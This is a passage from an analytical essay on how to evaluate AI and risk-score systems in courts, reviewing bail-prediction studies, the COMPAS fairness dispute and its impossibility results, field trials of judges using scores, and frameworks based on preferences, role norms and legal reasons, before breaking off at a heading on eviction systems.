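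Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, reduced both problems using bail decisions from New York City. They trained a program that builds many decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Because the court assigned cases more or less at random, strict and lenient judges received similar defendants, which allowed the researchers to compare the program with the stricter judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The program can then choose the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to detain. The outcomes of the remaining 80 are all known, so the researchers can compare them with those of the strict judge's 80. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers had to try a range of assumptions.

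In these simulations, the program cut the crime rate by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court. Both results come from the same improvement in prediction, and the choice between them again depends on how serious each type of error is considered to be. The program could also achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities in jailing.

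The judges struggled most with high-risk defendants. They released people with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as people with a 48% risk, and they gave too much weight to the current charge, so they often released high-risk people arrested for something minor. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, and this model reduced crime more than the judges did. It presumably reproduced their usual habits without the lapses. A program built to imitate judges can therefore do better than they do at their own stated objective, at least where their errors are irregular. The parking program did not outperform its judges, because they all overlooked the same rule.

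Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues warn that such comparisons can go wrong because of what they call *omitted payoffs*. If a judge releases a riskier defendant to protect that person's job or family, a test based only on missed court dates counts the release as a mistake. The researchers chose to study bail partly because the law limits what judges may consider in bail decisions, and their results held up when they allowed for judges who cared about employment or marriage. They could not allow for goals that the data did not reflect.

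Other comparisons are less favourable to the machine. In a study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues studied judges whose only options were release on signature, a small cash bond and a large one. The Public Safety Assessment's recommendations misclassified more defendants than the judges did and were needlessly harsh more often. Laboratory results are also mixed. In one well-known study, ordinary people did about as well as COMPAS, but they were told after each prediction whether they had been right, which no bail judge is. Participants in experiments without this feedback did considerably worse.

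### When judges beat the algorithm

The New York study compared a program working alone with judges working alone. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether judges improve on an algorithm when they override it. It covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool added points for factors such as age at first arrest and gave each defendant two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for failing to appear and one for a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 for a new arrest, about 16% of the cases.

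Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. A judge can override a recommendation without disagreeing about the defendant's risk, because a lenient judge may prefer a higher threshold for detention. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have produced at the same release rate. To estimate the outcomes of people judges had jailed, they extrapolated from judges who released nearly everyone with similar scores.

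On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

The better judges differed from the weaker ones in how they used facts the algorithm lacked. They did not override the algorithm more often, or for defendants whose recorded characteristics were different. In one example from the court's files, the tool recommended releasing a defendant with in-person check-ins, while a pretrial officer noted a threat to the victim or community, evidence of mental illness and an earlier release on similar charges. Such warnings were informative, but the weaker judges gave them too little weight and gave too much to an out-of-state address,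 which predicted little. In a survey, the weaker judges also attached more importance to race, while the better judges attached more to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

Weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant. After hearing the case of another person arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they released fewer people for several work periods. The drop reached about 12 percentage points, according to a graph in *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary by NBER, which issued the paper. The better judges showed no such drop. They were less likely than the weaker judges to have worked in law enforcement, but otherwise had similar politics, demographics and experience.

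A court might want to let only the best judges override the tool, but the study's estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify reliably who belonged to the 10%. The results also depend on local procedure. These judges usually made up their minds before the hearing, based on a short written report. The hearing itself lasted less than five minutes, and the prosecutor was almost never present. Judges who hear full argument may have more useful information to add, but also more irrelevant information to disregard.

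### COMPAS and two ideas of a fair score

A score can reach its stated objective on average and still have errors that fall unevenly across groups. In 2016, Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have had a high-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, black defendants were about half as likely as white defendants to have had a low-risk score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants.

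Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label meant the same for black and white defendants, because about the same share of those who received it in each group went on to reoffend. Anthony Flores and colleagues added that the scores were calibrated for both groups. Both sides read the data correctly but disagreed about what a fair score has to equalise. A small example shows why the tool could not meet both standards.

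In a hypothetical example, 50 of the 100 defendants in group A will reoffend, as will 40 of the 100 in group B. A tool scores each defendant's risk of reoffending as either 70% ("high") or 20% ("low"), and the scores are exactly calibrated in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 60 people, 42 reoffend | 40 people, 28 reoffend |
| Low score | 40 people, 8 reoffend | 60 people, 12 reoffend |
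| Non-reoffenders with a high score | 18 of 50 (36%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Reoffenders with a low score | 8 of 50 (16%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |

A high score means a 70% risk of reoffending in both groups, as Northpointe would want. But people who don't reoffend are nearly twice as likely to get a high score in group A as in group B. The designer could change who gets a high score so that both groups had group B's error rates. Then 35 reoffenders and 10 others in group A would have high scores, and a high score would mean a 78% risk in group A but still 70% in group B.

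Chouldechova gives the general relationship. If *p* is a group's *base rate* (the share who reoffend), PPV is the share of people with a high score who reoffend, FPR is the share of non-reoffenders with a high score, and FNR is the share of reoffenders with a low one, then:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If a high-risk label is equally likely to be correct for two groups, but the groups reoffend at different rates, the false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups. In the Broward County data, the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so any tool whose high-risk label was equally likely to be correct for both would have had unequal error rates. Raising the cutoff from 4 to 7 on the ten-point scale, as some of ProPublica's critics proposed, left a substantial imbalance in those rates.

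Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result without any cutoff. Let *x* be the average score of people who reoffend and *y* the average score of people who do not, and suppose that both averages are the same in the two groups. Calibration requires each group's average score to equal its base rate:

*p* × *x* + (1 − *p*) × *y* = *p*

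Rearranging gives *y*/(1 − *x*) = *p*/(1 − *p*). The left side is the same for both groups, so the right side must be too, and their base rates must therefore be equal. The only exception is a perfect score, with *x* = 1 and *y* = 0. The proof covers any way of assigning risk, so a judge who estimated every defendant's risk by intuition would face the same conflict. Similarly, a score that nearly satisfies all the conditions must either predict almost perfectly or apply to groups with almost equal base rates.

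An assessor who tests a system only for low total cost will side with Northpointe, because a single threshold gives the lowest expected cost when scores are calibrated and the same costs apply to everyone. In the example above with *h* = 2, bringing the error rates closer together would require the court to release some people in group A with a 70% risk, at a cost of 1.4 units each instead of 1, or jail some people in group B with a 20% risk, at a cost of 1 unit each instead of 0.4. This result holds only because the objective assigns no cost to unequal error rates. A legislature that cares about them can add that cost, and the policy with the lowest total cost may then change.

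How much the imbalance matters also depends on what a high score leads to. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives a longer penalty to everyone who scores above a cutoff. If a high score leads to 30 extra days in jail, the harmless people in group A serve 0.36 × 30 = 10.8 extra days on average, and those in group B serve 6. If it leads to drug treatment or help with housing instead, a mistaken high score may do no harm. The same error rates can therefore be a much more serious objection to a bail tool than to a tool that allocates support.

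Leaving race out of the inputs does not avoid the conflict, because the proof holds whether or not the tool uses race. Women reoffend less than men with similar records, so a score that leaves out sex may overstate women's risk. Vendors often cite research that found risk scores about equally valid across races. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that such research mostly checks whether high-risk labels mean the same for each group, so it does not address ProPublica's complaint about errors.

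### Rearrest and crime, prediction and justice

Courts cannot observe crime directly, so studies usually count new arrests or convictions. Suppose that defendants in two districts each have a 40% chance of committing a crime if released. Police arrest 60% of offenders in one district and 40% in the other, so the rearrest rates are 24% and 16%. With *h* = 5 and a threshold of 20%, a program trained on arrests would detain defendants from the heavily policed district and release the others. It would also pass a calibration check, since its predictions match the actual rearrest rates. Yet both groups exceed the threshold under the court's intended objective, because their chance of committing a crime is 40%.

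A test on the same kind of records cannot reveal this problem, because the test records have the same flaw as the training data. The problem also affects the fairness dispute, since differences in policing could account for part of the gap between the recorded base rates in Broward County. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in outcomes that depend less on policing, such as missed court dates. But a defendant who got the day wrong and one who fled the state both count as having failed to appear, and few judges would consider the two equally serious.

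The harm done by detention also varies. Under the threshold of 1/*h*, every detention counts as 1 unit of harm, whether it lasts two days or six months, and whether or not the defendant has small children at home. An assessor can vary this figure between defendants. If detaining a single parent counts as 2 units, the threshold with *h* = 5 rises from 0.2 to 0.4. Somebody then has to decide which circumstances count and by how much, and the objective soon becomes as contentious as the judging it was supposed to replace.

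Even perfect prediction would settle only part of most cases. A bail judge in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied may consider only the risk of misconduct, but a judge passing sentence also considers how serious the offence was and what punishment the offender deserves. A shoplifter and an arsonist may both have a 30% risk of reoffending but deserve different punishments. Virginia introduced a risk score to divert low-risk offenders from prison, and Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac estimated that following it strictly would have shortened sentences and reduced imprisonment but slightly increased reoffending. An assessor who looked only at reoffending would call that result a failure, even though it meets the legislature's main aim.

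Testing a system against its written objective has the weakness Russell found in the standard model, because the objective may omit something important. A bail program that ignored the defendants' children could score perfectly for years, with every figure reported to the court accurate.

### The unstated objectives of human judges

A defender of the test can reply that human judges also leave things out and do not state their objectives. For example, Manchanda and colleagues found that magistrates in Harris County, Texas, sometimes recommended a personal bond for defendants already facing felony charges, reasoning that the pending case would ensure punishment for any new crime. Some also seemed to grant personal bonds to people whom the immigration authorities wanted to hold, apparently expecting those authorities to deal with them. Neither practice follows from the defendant's risk alone,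 though both may be sensible.

Judges may also be protecting themselves. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed throughout. Avoiding blame may also explain some leniency. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found evidence that a recommendation to release reduces the consequences of a mistake for the judge.

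Judges are also inconsistent in how much weight they give to crime. A strict judge could reasonably give it more weight than a lenient one, and would then jail everyone the lenient judge jails, plus the next riskiest defendants. In New York, the stricter judges instead jailed additional people from all levels of risk. No single value of *h* explains that pattern. The same judge jails some defendants and releases others who are more dangerous, which is a poor result however much weight the judge gives to crime.

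The reply is a good argument for writing an objective down. Once a legislature has set *h* at 5, voters can object and a defendant's lawyer can argue that it should be 2, whereas nobody can easily contest a value that varies with the kind of week a judge is having. The reply is a weaker argument for letting a program apply the written objective. A judge with a strange view of risk affects one caseload, but a badly chosen value in a system that decides cases affects every defendant in the county at once, including those whom a dissenting judge would have released.

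A court can ask the vendor to repeat the test with different weights on each kind of error and different measures of the outcome. Some defendants will fall on the same side of the threshold every time. For the others, the recommendation depends on a choice of weights and measure that the software did not make. The court should identify these defendants before deciding how much to rely on the score.

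## Testing a court system by whether it serves human objectives

Under Russell's later definition, an AI system used in court is beneficial to the extent that people can expect its actions to achieve their objectives, whether or not anyone has written them down. Russell would measure success by "the real-world consequences of deploying the system", not by the accuracy of its predictions. A bail score that predicts well but leaves crime, missed court dates and time in jail unchanged would fail this test.

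Before measuring whether a court system serves human objectives, the assessor has to decide whose objectives count. An assessor can judge a household robot by its owner's objectives, but a court has no owner, and the people who depend on it want different things.

### Parties, judges, legislators and the public

In a parking appeal, the driver wants the court to cancel the fine and the city wants the court to uphold it. The judge wants to rule correctly, and may also want to get through the scheduled cases on time. The council that passed the bylaw wanted to free up parking spaces and give drivers ten minutes' leeway. Residents want low taxes, and a fair hearing if they are ever fined.

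The parties have the most at stake, but no program can give both what they want. They might agree on a procedure, such as a prompt decision by someone who has read both sides' evidence, but a party with a weak case often gains from delay. A program can learn more easily from judges, because they correct its drafts and reject its recommendations. But judges also have their own objectives, and Angelova and colleagues' study of bail decisions before elections suggests that one of these is keeping their jobs.

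Adding up everybody's preferences, the obvious compromise, can lead a court system to rule against someone who is in the right. Suppose a driver has a sound defence against a fine, but the whole town dislikes him. Losing would reduce his welfare by 100 units, while each of 10,000 residents would get 0.02 units of pleasure from his defeat, or 200 units in total. A program that maximises total welfare would uphold the fine, because the soundness of his defence doesn't affect the sum. In a larger crowd, even weaker feelings would outweigh his loss, and courts exist partly to protect people from being punished because a crowd dislikes them.

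The economist John Harsanyi, whose work Russell cites, proposed leaving malicious preferences out of the total. That would exclude the residents' pleasure, but an innocent preference can have the same effect. If skipping the hearing saved each resident 0.02 units in taxes, upholding the fine would again give the higher total.

A better argument for adding up is that the sum should cover the whole practice, not a single case. Everyone is safer in a town whose courts protect people who have a sound defence. If that security is worth 0.05 units to each resident, the total is 500 units, which outweighs the 200. This argument works where residents can imagine being in the litigant's place, but it is less reassuring for a foreigner facing deportation, whose situation most voters never expect to share.

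Russell treats serving several people as an unsolved problem. The difficulties he mentions are people with evil preferences, people who want to be better off than others, and the lack of a common scale for comparing one person's gain with another's loss. He also cites an extension of the assistance game by Arnaud Fickinger and colleagues (2020), in which one machine helps several people. A theorem about voting implies that almost any rule for choosing among three or more outcomes sometimes gives somebody a reason to misstate their preferences. Fickinger and colleagues showed that people reveal their preferences honestly if they first have to earn a large enough share of the reward by their own work, because they would then lose too much by pretending. Litigants don't have to do such work, so a driver can exaggerate the harm a fine would do and lose nothing unless somebody checks.

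### Enacted law as a partial statement of shared objectives

Legislatures already have a procedure for combining what people want. Russell counts social structures as evidence of human preferences, and a statute seems a good example. The ten-minute grace period is a compromise between drivers and the city, made by councillors whom both could lobby and vote out. It is also public, so drivers can rely on it when they park. A program that follows the bylaw does not have to work out again how much a driver's convenience is worth.

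The law is incomplete and imperfect evidence of people's shared objectives. Some statutes are old, and some reflect the wishes of whoever lobbied hardest. Children and most foreign residents had no vote on them. Statutes also leave many questions open, such as what counts as a reasonable excuse, and a clear statute can still be unjust. But any other evidence a court might use, such as opinion polls or the judge's own sense of the public mood, has similar faults and less authority.

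A more serious difficulty is that courts treat law as binding, not as evidence of what people want. Suppose a program built on Russell's principles treats the bylaw as strong evidence of what residents want, then learns from a reliable survey that 80% of them now oppose the grace period. It might start upholding fines for seven-minute overstays before the council has voted on any change. A judge would have to cancel those fines, because the bylaw binds the court until the council repeals it.

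A designer could reply that people also want courts to apply the law until the legislature changes it, and that a good machine would learn this preference too. This is reasonable, but the machine would have to give that preference enough weight to outweigh the results of any survey about a particular law. The law would then work as a limit on what the machine may do. Uncertainty about objectives would still be useful where the law leaves a question open, because it would give the machine good reason to ask a judge, for example, whether a flat tyre is a reasonable excuse.

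### The norms of a judge's role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) proposes a target other than preferences. It argues that preferences are a suitable guide only for systems with a narrow job, where people can readily trade one value against another, as shoppers do with price and quality. In other settings, a person's preferences may be incomplete, change over time, or be morally unacceptable. People also adapt their preferences to bad conditions. A litigant who has waited three years for a hearing may be grateful for any decision, and a court that measured satisfaction would count this as success.

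Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue instead that a system should meet the standards that go with its task and role. They point out that much of the data developers now call preferences already consists of judgments against such standards. When raters say how well an answer follows an instruction, they are judging whether it is a good answer of its type, not whether it makes their lives better. On this view, the test for a system used in court is whether it does what a good judge should do, even if the litigants, the judge and most of the public would prefer something else in a particular case.

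Lawyers broadly agree on much of what a judge's role requires, and an assessor can test for it.

| What the role requires | A way to check it |
|---|---|
| Hear both sides | Remove one party's reply from the file and see whether the program notices |
| Treat the parties alike | Change a party's name, wealth or popularity and see whether the ruling changes |
| Apply the law in force | Change the law, keep the facts and see whether the ruling follows |
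| Answer the loser's main argument | Ask the losing side's lawyer whether the reasons deal with it |
| Leave open questions to someone with authority | Include cases the law does not settle and see whether the program flags them |

A program can fail several of these checks and still have a high average score. If one side's reply affects the result in only 3% of cases, a program that never reads replies loses at most three points, but it denies that side a hearing in every case.

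An advisory tool has a different role from a judge, who eventually has to stop listing objections and rule. A good law clerk points out weaknesses in the judge's view. The Shenzhen system drafts reasons for a conclusion the judge has already reached, which is part of a clerk's job, but it does not necessarily point out weaknesses in that conclusion.

Programs also need a way to reason about norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that imitation is enough, because if a program only copies human verdicts, nobody can check its reasoning in an unfamiliar case. They suggest combining language models with formal methods, such as *argumentation frameworks*, which record which arguments attack which others and work out which ones survive. In a parking appeal, the city argues that the driver overstayed. The driver attacks this argument by citing the grace period, and the city attacks that reply by pointing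 out that the grace period excludes loading bays. If nothing defeats the city's last point, the driver's reply fails and the city's first argument stands. An assessor can follow each step, though somebody still has to decide whether the space was a loading bay.

The two approaches usually agree because, as a supporter of Russell can point out, people usually want judges to behave like judges. They differ when a majority no longer wants this in a particular case, and the role then gives the unpopular driver more protection. But role norms do not determine how much delay is worth accepting for a more careful hearing, and somebody has to write them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate the norms, which raises the question of whose wishes count again, though in a milder form.

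### What judges do with a risk score

Deferring to a person improves decisions only if that person corrects more errors than they introduce, as the off-switch game showed. Field studies of risk scores are the best available test of whether judges meet this condition.

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, which scores defendants on nine facts about their age and record. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or a *signature bond*, which requires no payment. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), a clerk numbered the cases as they arrived. Prosecutors could not manipulate this number, which determined whether the judge saw the score. In both groups, the judge had other information about each defendant.

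*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the score was hidden and in 75.5% when it was visible, so most of the agreement had nothing to do with the advice. Even with the score visible, the judge departed from about 24% of all recommendations and from 48% of those for cash bail.

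Random assignment also gets round the problem that nobody knows how defendants given bail would have behaved without it. Suppose each half of the trial contains 750 people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to 600 of them without the score and to 620 with it, using the score has spared 20 people unnecessary bail. The researchers do not need to know the figure of 750, because it is about the same in both halves and cancels out when they subtract.

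Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's error rate. They also found that the judge did not become reliably better at choosing which recommendations to reject. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes that these results are seriously limited because the data come from a single judge.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results, which cover cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Here too, the score changed decisions but not outcomes. Among defendants with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the score was available and 58% when it was not. Among all defendants, 28% were accused of a new crime before their case ended when the score was available and 27% when it was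 not, a difference that could easily be chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not change significantly either.

Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The score may have been poor at separating high-risk from low-risk people in that county, or bail itself may have hardly affected behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If so, even perfect advice could have prevented misconduct only among that 5%.

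A larger trial in four Utah counties takes this point further. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, argue that a risk score leaves out what would happen if the judge did intervene. Suppose two defendants each have a 60% chance of committing a crime if released without bail. Bail would reduce the first defendant's risk to 20% and leave the second's unchanged. If bail does 1 unit of harm and a crime does 5, the expected harm is:

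| | Release | Cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| First defendant | 0.6 × 5 = 3 | 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 2 |
| Second defendant | 0.6 × 5 = 3 | 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4 |

Two defendants can have the same risk score even when the court should set bail for one and release the other. A *triage score* would distinguish them by estimating what would happen under each decision. Imai and colleagues have set out the mathematics but have not yet built such a score for any court.

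Utah's judges decided from paper files, without a hearing, and were much harsher than the tool. In cases where it recommended release, they imposed cash bail about 72% of the time when they saw its advice and about 80% of the time when they did not. Whether the advice helped depends on how much harm is assigned to bail. If that harm is large, the decisions made with the advice tend to be better, mainly because they involved less bail. At other values, the data do not show whether the advice helped, and Imai and colleagues leave the choice of values to policymakers.

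In the early 2000s, Virginia introduced a risk score for diverting low-risk offenders from prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compares offenders just below the cutoff for a lighter recommendation with those just above it. The two groups were nearly identical except for the recommendation, but those just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Even so, judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion.

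To estimate the score's overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders who were eligible for it with those who were not, before and after it was introduced. Imprisonment shifted from low-scoring to high-scoring offenders, but the total stayed the same. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

| | Dane County | Utah | Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Bail | Bail | Sentence for a non-violent felony |
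| Comparison | Score shown or hidden at random | Score shown or hidden at random | Eligible and ineligible offenders, before and after |
| Departures from the advice | 24% of cases | 52% of cases | Over half of recommended diversions |
| Effect on decisions | Agreement up 6 points | Agreement up 6 points | Shorter sentences for low scores, longer for high |
| Effect on outcomes | None detected | Depends on the harm assigned to bail | No robust fall in reoffending |

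Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review this and other research and conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges, with no sign that judges rely on them too heavily. In Virginia, judges used the score less over time. A court should be careful about extending this conclusion to language models, because a number is easier to ignore than a finished draft that answers every point. Even a simple recommendation can affect close cases. Albright found that recommendations for leniency increased lenient bail decisions for borderline defendants by 30% to 40%.

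### When an override is a mistake

Whether the judges in these studies wasted good advice depends on what they were trying to achieve. In Virginia, judges were especially lenient with young offenders, who reoffend more often and therefore have high scores. Many lawyers consider young people less blameworthy, so a judge may spare a 19-year-old prison while accepting that the risk is high. Following the scores strictly would have raised young offenders' chance of imprisonment by 15 percentage points relative to older offenders, but with judges free to depart from the scores, the increase was 4 points.

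In the published version of their study (2024), Stevenson and Doleac take such departures as a sign that judges had other objectives. Russell wants machines to learn this kind of information from people. A program that treated each override as evidence of the judges' objectives could infer that the court values leniency toward young defendants, an objective nobody had built into the score.

But the same program would also learn to favour white offenders, because Virginia's judges were more lenient with them than with black offenders who had the same score. Leniency toward young offenders and leniency toward white offenders are similar patterns in the data, and the judges' behaviour alone doesn't show that a court should keep the first and eliminate the second. The program would need a standard from outside that behaviour, such as a law against discrimination or the role norms that Zhi-Xuan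 and colleagues recommend. In this respect their criticism of preferences seems right.

Bail should be a cleaner test than sentencing, since judges in places such as the city that Angelova and colleagues studied are allowed to consider only the risk of misconduct. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a reluctance to jail teenagers affects bail decisions as well, and that studies comparing bail judges with an algorithm therefore overestimate how often the judges misjudge risk. They may be right, but the law recognises leniency for that reason as a legitimate aim only in sentencing, not in bail.

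The evidence on whether to defer also differs from place to place. Most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied would have done better to follow the algorithm. In Dane County, the judge was less likely to impose unnecessary bail than the score was to recommend it. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that people should prefer the judge to the score alone if they consider an unnecessary cash bail at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date. When the comparison is with a violent crime instead, the threshold is only 0.35. The data did not favour the score alone at any ratio they tried. A court cannot rely on another county's result, because the judges, the score's local formula and the effect of bail may all be different.

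Assessors can learn more when judges override the tool if the judges record a short reason each time. A judge who writes "The file omits a threat made last week" is correcting a fact, and later outcomes can show whether such corrections help. A judge who writes "He is 19" is expressing an objective, and a legislature or appeal court can say whether it is a proper one. Without the reasons, an assessor would see both only as disagreements with the tool. Judges sometimes leave out what influenced them, so the assessor also needs to compare how often they override the tool for similar defendants of different races.

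### What people regard as fair

Litigants and the public care about how a court treats people as well as what it decides. Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), asked people to rate the fairness of imaginary proceedings before a human or an AI judge. Participants considered the human judge fairer. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and when people could understand its decision. Participants rated an AI judge that offered both about as fair as a human judge who offered neither.

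Much of the gap seemed to come from doubts about the AI's accuracy and thoroughness. This suggests that people prefer human judges partly because they expect them to do better work, an expectation that could change as people see what AI systems can do. *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (Yalcin et al., 2023) found a similar preference, even though participants recognised that an algorithm would be faster and cheaper. Trust in the algorithm was especially low in emotionally difficult cases.

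These experiments measure the reactions of people reading about a case, not of people who have just lost one. They are still relevant to Russell's definition, because if people want a hearing, a machine that serves their objectives has to provide one. But a vendor could improve the fairness ratings by adding a hearing that has no effect on the ruling. An assessor can check for this by running the same cases with and without what the parties said at the hearing. If a driver produced a decisive receipt there, for example, including it should change the ruling.

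### Litigants as means

In late 2019, the Internet Court in Hangzhou, China, released a video of a pre-trial meeting led by a computer-generated judge. In *All Rise for the Honourable Robot Judge?* (Chesterman, Bennett Moses and Pagallo, 2023), the Singapore law professor Simon Chesterman, whose two co-authors respond to him, argues that using AI in this way implies an instrumental view of law, which treats the parties as means to a goal such as efficiency or social order. A rational answer is enough for many questions, but he thinks that for others the answer may matter less than how and why somebody reached it and who is accountable for the consequences.

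His objection applies to Russell's definition even if the machine identifies everyone's objectives perfectly. Suppose it finds that punishing one innocent person would reassure a frightened city. If the machine only adds up what people want, it treats that person as a means of calming the public.

One reply is that human courts also use people for further goals, as when a judge openly gives a shoplifter a longer sentence to deter others. Most moral traditions reject treating someone *merely* as a means, and a court can avoid this by punishing only the guilty and listening to them first. The same limits could apply to software. Delay also matters, since a court that keeps a tenant or a creditor waiting two years to preserve a human ritual is not putting the parties first.

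These replies answer the charge that AI must treat litigants as means, but not Chesterman's point about accountability. If a judge punishes an innocent person, people can appeal, demand an explanation and perhaps remove the judge. If a program does so, responsibility may be spread among a vendor, a ministry and the people who chose the training data. A legislature can reduce the problem by making a named official answerable for each ruling, but that official needs the time and authority to change the ruling.

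Chesterman also describes a Chinese system that shows judges similar past cases and issues an "abnormal judgment warning" if a proposed ruling departs too far from them. Russell wants machines to defer to people, but here the judge is under pressure to defer to the machine. The judge is formally free to ignore the warning, which a correct ruling in an unusual case will trigger as readily as a mistaken one. An assessor who asks only whether the judge has the last word will miss this pressure. It would be more useful to know what happens to judges who ignore the warning.

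### Reasons as part of judicial power

The Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira argues that a court has authority to bind the parties only if it can offer a justification for the particular case "that a human judge has authored and can defend" (summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power*, 2026). Courts usually have to give reasons, and he treats this as a condition of their authority as well as what most people consider it, a safeguard that helps the public and higher courts catch mistakes. He argues that statistical systems cannot supply the required justification, however accurate they are on average, because they produce correlations.

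De Oliveira therefore distinguishes support from substitution by whose reasoning has legal effect. A tool may summarise evidence or suggest a sentence as long as the ruling still rests on the human judge's reasons. This resembles Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument about the syntax monster, but he adds a condition about authorship. Even a hand-written program that cites the correct rule for each case, as the British nationality program did, would fail this condition.

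The authorship condition is hard to apply when a judge and a model both contribute to the text. If a judge in Shenzhen changes two sentences out of a hundred in the model's draft, it is unclear who wrote the justification. If a signature were enough, every signed draft would pass, but requiring the judge to type each word would exclude drafts by human law clerks, which many courts have long accepted. A more workable test is whether the judge can defend the reasons without help. A chief judge could check this by picking a few rulings at random and asking the judge in each case to explain the ruling and answer the losing party's best point.

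De Oliveira describes judicial power as legal systems now understand it, but legislatures can change it. Juries in many countries decide cases without giving reasons, and people pay fixed penalties that no judge has explained to them. Defenders of automation could propose settling small disputes without reasons too, with a reasoned human decision for anyone who asks. This seems acceptable for a parking fine if asking is free and simple. It would serve someone facing prison badly, because they may be unable to demand a human decision, and De Oliveira's argument is strongest in such cases.

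### JUSTICE's goal-led procedure

JUSTICE (2025), a British law reform charity, offers a framework that starts from the purposes of the justice system, so it does not need to add up everyone's preferences. It has two requirements. First, the use of AI must aim to advance at least one of three goals: equal and effective access to justice, fair and lawful decisions, and openness to scrutiny. Second, everyone involved in designing, developing or deploying the AI system has a duty to protect the rule of law and human rights. If significant risks to either appear, they must pause, rethink, redesign or stop.

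The framework is deliberately simple, so a court has to add its own measurements. For the parking program, an assessor could proceed as follows:

1. *Name the goal.* "Clear the queue by summer" is not one of the three. The court has to say what a shorter queue is for, such as giving drivers with a sound defence an answer before they have to pay.
2. *Measure progress towards it.* The assessor counts how many of those drivers get their fines cancelled and how long they wait, including drivers who appeal without a lawyer or in a second language.
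3. *Check the other goals.* Suppose 40 of 1,000 appeals come from drivers who overstayed by less than ten minutes. The judges used to reject all 40 after nine months, and the program rejects all 40 within a week. Compared with the judges, it has done no harm and saved time. Measured against the goal of lawful decisions, it is wrong 40 times.
4. *Look for wider risks.* JUSTICE groups these into technical faults, harm to individuals and harm to the system. Fast rejections might, for instance, discourage drivers from appealing at all, which would shorten the queue further and look like success.
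5. *Assign responsibility.* JUSTICE expects bodies that know the law well, such as a justice ministry, to set clear limits for technology companies, but it does not excuse the companies. Here the court should supply the bylaw and the vendor should test the program against it.
6. *Agree in advance when to stop.* The court might suspend the program if a monthly check of 200 rulings finds more than two that reject a sound defence, and name the official who has to do it.

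The third step makes this procedure better than a comparison with past practice. An assessor who starts from what judges already do, or from what users say they like, could easily approve the program, while one who starts from the aim of lawful decisions will check the bylaw.

JUSTICE's framework does not settle what to do when its goals conflict. Suppose the vendor adds the grace period, and the program now wrongly rejects 12 sound defences in every 1,000 appeals, compared with 5 for careful judges, but drivers wait a week instead of nine months. Access has improved, but lawfulness has declined. The court could let the program cancel fines itself and send every proposed rejection to a judge, so that no driver loses without a human decision. Drivers with a sound defence would mostly get a quick answer, while the others would wait longer. Whether that is worth the judges' time depends on how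 many rejections the program proposes and whether the judges read the files or just approve its proposals.

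## Three eviction systems compared under each definition

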